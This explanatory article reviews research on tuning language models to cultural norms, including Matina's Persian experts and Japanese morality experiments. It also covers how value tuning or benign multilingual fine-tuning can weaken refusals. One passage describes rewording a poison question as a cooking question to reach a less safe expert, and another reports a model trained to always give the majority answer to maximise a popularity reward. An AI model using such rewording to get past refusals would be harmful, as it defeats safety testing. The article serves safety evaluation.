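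Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to rewards for its answers, did worse in Ziaei's tests on Qwen 3.5 9B. Rewarding accuracy changed almost nothing. Another reward depended on how popular each answer was in the person's country, with the most common answer receiving the full reward. This lowered the spread ratio to 0.21, from 0.70 under the accuracy reward, because a model scores higher by always giving the most common answer. In the religious services example, doing so receives a reward of 1, while answering in the true proportions averages 0.59.

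Ziaei also tried sending 5 per cent of the questions to an untuned model. This raised the overall ratio from 0.51 to 0.62 and Nigeria's from 0.13 to 0.36, but lowered accuracy by 1.3 points. The untuned model was right only 39 per cent of the time on its own, so the variety it added may have little to do with how Nigerians disagree.

Prompting can help without further training. When Ziaei asked GPT-4o to state a probability for each answer and then drew answers at random from those probabilities, the distance to human answers fell from 0.63 to 0.57. Answers to the question about wife-beating went from no spread to almost exactly the human amount. But the overall spread ratio rose from 0.61 to 1.34, overshooting the human level, and answers on the importance of family, which nearly all people agree on, were twice as spread out as human answers. Accuracy fell by about 12 points. Some loss is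 unavoidable, because drawing answers in exactly the human proportions scores lower on exact match than always giving the most common answer.

Czolgowski and Iyasele cite a study by Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto in which models could often describe a group's spread of opinion accurately but failed to reproduce it when answering one question at a time. Describing the spread may be more useful for an assistant anyway, since a user who asks what Iranians think about divorce learns more from hearing how they disagree than from one randomly chosen opinion.

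Another option is to give the model more information about each person. *Mitigating Identity Essentialism in LLM Agents with Longitudinal Life Trajectories* (2026) found that simulated people with fixed identity labels were too similar within groups and too different between them. On a scale where higher values mean more sharply separated groups, real people scored −0.02 and simulated people scored 0.19. Its remedy, LifeMem, gives each simulated person a memory of lifetime events, which brought both the overall spread and the differences within groups closer to human data. LifeMem suits simulations, where researchers can invent or obtain a life history, better than a chatbot that knows little about its user.

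A model can predict the correct proportions for every question and still simulate unrealistic people. Suppose half of a country attends services weekly and half thinks divorce is never justifiable. A model could get both figures right and still make weekly attenders no more likely than anyone else to oppose divorce. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* notes that a model trained on isolated questions can't learn which answers tend to go together. The first stage of its method therefore trains a LoRA adapter only to predict how common each answer is, and a later stage uses those rates as targets when generating complete questionnaires.

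## Whose norms does a model learn when it is tuned to a language?

A model tuned to a language learns the norms of whoever wrote and selected its training examples, and many speakers of the language may not share those norms. Hosseinbeigi and colleagues designed Matina to embody "Iranian cultural values", but they put the number of Persian speakers at more than 110 million. Iran has only about 90 million inhabitants, so many of these speakers must live elsewhere, mainly in Afghanistan, where the language is officially called Dari, and Tajikistan, where it is called Tajik.

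Iranians also disagree with one another. A Sunni shopkeeper in Kurdistan and a secular student in Tehran may both type in Persian but have very different views on living together before marriage. Matina's socio-cultural expert was trained on pairs, each with one preferred answer. That answer can describe a disagreement, but if it takes a side, training makes the other side's answer less likely.

### Japanese norms in English text

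The language of a training text and the norms in it usually change together, but an experiment with Japanese models varied them separately. *Does Cross-Cultural Alignment Change the Commonsense Morality of Language Models?* (Jinnai, 2024) used two collections of short sentences about everyday conduct, each sentence labelled morally wrong or acceptable. Crowd workers in Japan supplied one collection, and crowd workers in the United States, Canada and Britain supplied the other. Jinnai machine-translated each collection into the other language, which gave four training sets of 14,000 examples, and tuned the models on these sets with LoRA and DPO, using the correct label as the preferred answer and the wrong label as the rejected one. The table shows how often the models correctly judged new sentences from the Japanese collection.

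| Training data | CALM2 | llm-jp | Swallow |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (three examples in the prompt) | 55.6% | 42.9% | 56.8% |
| Japanese norms, in Japanese | 78.4% | 75.8% | 78.1% |
| Japanese norms, in English | 67.7% | 70.3% | 76.3% |
| Western norms, in Japanese | 49.1% | 63.2% | 75.5% |
| Western norms, in English | 53.4% | 67.0% | 70.8% |

Japanese norms written in English gave higher accuracy than Western norms written in Japanese for all three models, though by only 0.8 points for Swallow. On average, replacing Western norms with Japanese ones in Japanese text raised accuracy by 14.8 points. Replacing English text with Japanese text raised accuracy by 6.0 points when the norms were Japanese and lowered it by 1.1 points when they were Western.

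Culture may not explain all of the advantage of the Japanese norms. The Japanese examples came from the same collection as the test, so they probably resembled it in topic and style. Jinnai also points out that the two groups of workers came from different crowd platforms. Training also taught the models how to do the task. The untuned llm-jp scored 42.9 per cent on questions with two possible answers, and even training on Western norms in English raised this to 67.0.

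In a second experiment, Jinnai trained CALM2 on ordinary chatbot requests translated from English. A separate model picked the better of two answers to each request, and only about 0.4 per cent of that model's training messages were in Japanese. Accuracy on the Japanese collection still rose from 55.6 to 72.1 per cent, so either the two cultures share much of their everyday morality or the training mostly made CALM2 better at following instructions. Accuracy on the Western collection fell from 75.4 to 61.2 per cent, although the paper's conclusion lists this as an improvement. Jinnai suspects that CALM2's English had deteriorated, in which case the fall is weak evidence about its morals.

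Each sentence also has only one correct label. "I'm addicted to gambling" counts as morally wrong in the Japanese collection, but some Japanese people presumably regard addiction as an illness.

### Language as a clue to culture

Language still matters, because models use it as a clue to the user's culture. In *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, Jain and Chopra (2026) gave five models 20 requests for advice in six languages. The requests contained no cultural details. Another model, given the answers in English translation, usually assigned them to the culture associated with the language of the request. The study is small and uses a model as judge, but other evidence supports its finding. In *CulturALL* (2026), translating cultural questions into English lowered accuracy by about 8 percentage points, to 36.4 per cent, though the translations may have lost some information. The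 usual explanation, which *Cultural (In)Competence* (2026) also gives, is that texts in a culture's main language contain knowledge that is rarer in other languages.

The language a user writes in is a useful clue to their norms when an Iranian writes in Persian, but it can mislead the model when an Afghan writes in Persian or an Iranian writes in English.

Some training methods make a model answer the same way in every language, which weakens language as a clue to the user's country. This is useful for a question such as what percentage of the body is water, but harmful for one such as which number to call in an emergency. Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment*, applied four such methods to a 12-billion-weight Gemma model in six languages. All four raised average scores on general knowledge, by up to 2.3 points, and lowered them on local knowledge, by up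 to 3.4 points. Han and colleagues had removed the country from the local questions, so the model had to infer it from the language. For Spanish, they counted Spain's answers as correct, so an answer true only in Mexico could count as wrong.

Even when a language is spoken mainly in one country, models may not follow that country's values. In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, six models simulated how ten random people would respond on various topics. When prompted in Dutch, five matched American survey answers better than Dutch ones. Three matched American answers better than Danish ones when prompted in Danish, and none showed the equivalent pattern in Portuguese. How consistently a model took the same positions when asked again predicted its match with local values better than its language skills did.

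Models can also recognise a user's background without acting on it. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) includes a small trial with translated conversations, in which the models often failed to adapt their answers even though the language made the user's background almost trivial to infer. The study treats each country as a culture but notes that region, language and religion would give finer divisions.

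### Who chooses the preferred answers?

For Matina's socio-cultural expert, the people who wrote the source books and the political and social websites were the first to influence the answers. They are not a cross-section of Iranians. Publishing a book in Iran also requires a permit from the Ministry of Culture and Islamic Guidance, so a collection of Iranian books probably under-represents views that the state rejects.

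Language models then wrote most of the examples, and these models carry values from their own training. Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, warn that a model trained on GPT-4's writing may pick up GPT-4's values. Matina's rejected answers include some that Llama wrote to represent what a non-Iranian would say, but some Iranians hold views that Llama would label non-Iranian. For example, an Iranian who sees nothing wrong with introducing a boyfriend to a grandmother might find that opinion among the rejected answers.

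Human evaluators corrected and scored many of the pairs, but people can overlook values they take for granted. Arora and colleagues had a model label chatbot answers by the values they expressed, then asked three annotators to check the labels. The annotators confirmed 97 per cent of the labels for deception but only 38 per cent of those for empathy. Arora and colleagues suggest that people expect empathy from every chatbot and notice it only when there is an unusual amount. Similarly, Iranian evaluators might not notice that an answer assumes the user is Muslim.

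The developer chooses the sources, the evaluators and the score an answer needs to pass. These choices can matter more than the web text a model first learned from. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite a study by David Rozado in which most chat models leaned left on political tests but had been fairly neutral before instruction training. Funders can also influence the developer's choices. Iran's National Artificial Intelligence Organization helped fund Matina's text corpus, though the Matina paper contains no evidence that the organization influenced the answers.

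### The case for local control, and the case against

Hosseinbeigi and colleagues argue that local tuning prevents models from misrepresenting a people's moral values, laws and traditions. *Multilingual != Multicultural* adds that a few American companies build many of the most widely used models and typically employ American workers to rate the answers. It proposes that more communities take part in development. Jinnai likewise recommends annotations by members of the community concerned. The experiment supports this, since every model did best on the Japanese test with Japanese norms in the original Japanese.

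However, local developers can also favour some of their compatriots over others. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) warns that training towards any fixed set of values may over-represent some moral or cultural perspectives and under-represent others. A panel of educated people from the capital could cause this imbalance as easily as a foreign company. Tuning can make it worse by flattening differences between groups, a trade-off that *Aligned but Flattened* describes.

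*When Personas Become Harmful* (2026) makes a different argument against leaving values entirely to each group. Even well-aligned models such as GPT-4o-mini could produce harmful answers when they took on personas with strong values. The paper proposes training models on UNESCO's principles of global citizenship, so that they can express different values within common limits. In the tests, this reduced harmful output while the models stayed reasonably faithful to their personas. But somebody also has to choose the common limits, and a government or religious community that rejects them would see this as another form of outside control.

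The conflict may affect a fairly small share of questions. *The Alignment Veto* (2025), which examines whether safety training suppresses cultural knowledge, sorted 864 survey questions asked in the Middle East and North Africa and found that only 29 concerned topics that Western safety training commonly targets, such as gender equality, domestic violence and the acceptance of gay people. A second method that did not depend on the researchers' judgement flagged 222 questions, including all 29.

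On such topics, it helps to separate describing a norm from recommending it. Local people are usually the best source on how common a view is and what happens to those who defy it. That knowledge doesn't give them as much authority over what a model should advise a particular woman to do, especially if the people who chose the answers don't share her situation.

### Does tuning to values make a model less safe?

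Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Harms of Value-Aligned LLMs*, tested whether training a model to hold certain values makes it more harmful. They used LoRA to make 154 versions of Llama-2 7B, each with a different profile of ten basic values, such as tradition, power and hedonism. They based 140 profiles on real respondents to the European Social Survey. The other 14 were extreme profiles in which only one value, or one group of related values, mattered.

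On prompts chosen to elicit toxic text, the tuned models had an average toxicity probability of 30.9 per cent, compared with 17.0 per cent for the untuned model. Describing the values in the untuned model's prompt raised its average only to 17.7 per cent. The training data did not seem toxic, since an automatic classifier rated only 5 of more than 8,000 samples as potentially toxic. LoRA tuning does not always have this effect. Training on dialogue summaries gave 17.6 per cent, and training on grammar correction or general instructions gave about 5 per cent.

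The effect depended on the value. Models with strong hedonism, for instance, produced more sexual content and more advice on causing physical harm, while those with strong achievement values produced less hate speech. In three categories of harmful request, the tuned models were slightly safer than the untuned one. For requests about deception, for example, their average harmfulness score was 3.43 out of 5, compared with 3.51 for the untuned model. But the untuned model already complied with many of the harmful requests, so this experiment can't show whether value tuning would make a model that reliably refuses them start to comply.

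Arora and colleagues tested refusals more directly. They trained eight models on 15 values, using LoRA adapters of rank 4 and DPO, and gave them 500 harmful instructions. Training on empathy, honesty, legality or privacy made refusals more common, while training on deception, violence or creativity made them less common. Creativity reduced refusals the most, perhaps partly because its training set had 30,779 pairs, compared with 637 for violence. Training on any of the values also made the models more validating towards users.

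It is hard to know how much of this came from the adapters, because the safety test combined training with an instruction in the prompt to express the value. The prompt had a much stronger effect than training on models that already followed instructions. For the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1, training alone raised the share of answers expressing the intended value from 2.8 to 4.3 per cent, the prompt alone raised it to 16.2 per cent, and the two together raised it to 21.5 per cent.

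Neither study tuned a model to a culture. Choi and colleagues used individuals' values and worked only in English, and Arora and colleagues defined values as traits of conversation. The results show that training on values can make a model more or less safe, but they don't show how training on Iranian or Japanese norms would affect safety.

### Harmless text can change refusals too

Tuning a model to a new language can affect its safety even when the training text contains nothing about values or harm. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to tune six small Gemma, Llama and Qwen models on 1,000 harmless examples, separately in English and eight other languages. Including repeated runs and different settings, they compared 357 models, mainly on 440 harmful requests in English and in the language of tuning.

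The results varied widely by model and language. After training in Portuguese, Gemma-3-4B complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. When tested in English, however, the same base model usually became less compliant after training in another language, so an English safety test would have missed the problem. The 1-billion-weight Gemma became more compliant after training in every language except Irish. The smallest Qwen became less compliant after training in every language except Chinese, perhaps because its general quality had declined.

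Most runs multiplied the adapter's correction by 8, but safety also changed in runs that multiplied it by 2, as Matina does. The models had at most 4 billion weights, half as many as Matina's base model, and Persian was not among the nine languages. None of Matina's published evaluations measured its response to harmful requests, so it is unknown whether its experts refuse them as reliably as the base model does.

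These findings also matter for research on values. If a model tuned on Iranian norms complied with more harmful requests, the norms might not be responsible. A second adapter trained on the same amount of neutral Persian text would help separate the effects of the norms and the language.

### Can separate experts make these choices easier to reverse?

A developer can switch off a separate expert, and a tester can ask the model the same questions with the expert on and off.

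Czolgowski and Iyasele describe OpinionGPT, a system built by Haller, Aynetdinov and Akbik. It has eleven LoRA adapters on one Llama 2 model, each trained to reflect the bias of a group defined by geography, politics, gender or age. Users choose the bias themselves, so they know which one they are getting. Matina uses a classifier to choose the expert, but it could show users the active expert's name beside each answer.

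If Matina's socio-cultural expert is removed or turned off, users get the norms that Llama learned from its own training data and raters, not a neutral model. Nor can anyone delete one objectionable norm by removing a particular row of the matrices, because training spreads what the model learns across many weights. To find out where a norm came from, people need the training examples and their sources. Matina AI has posted datasets, but the examples drawn from books leave out the authors' names, so it would be difficult to trace an opinion to its author.

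The socio-cultural expert also learned from both background text and preferred answers, so switching it off removes the knowledge along with the opinions. A developer could avoid this by training one adapter on the background text and then a second on the preferred answers. Switching off the second would keep the knowledge, and another group could train a replacement on its own preferred answers.

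A router adds its own safety problem. If one expert refuses harmful requests less reliably than the others, a user may be able to get a request routed to that expert by rewording it, for example by presenting a question about poison as one about cooking. Each expert therefore needs its own safety test in both Persian and English.

Separate experts for Iran, Afghanistan and Tajikistan would be a natural next step. Tajik normally uses the Cyrillic alphabet, so a router could recognise it easily. Dari and Iranian Persian share a script and much of their vocabulary, so short questions are harder to tell apart. Within Iran, the text of a question will rarely reveal whether the user is Sunni, Shia or secular, but an expert trained to explain how Iranians disagree could answer without that information.
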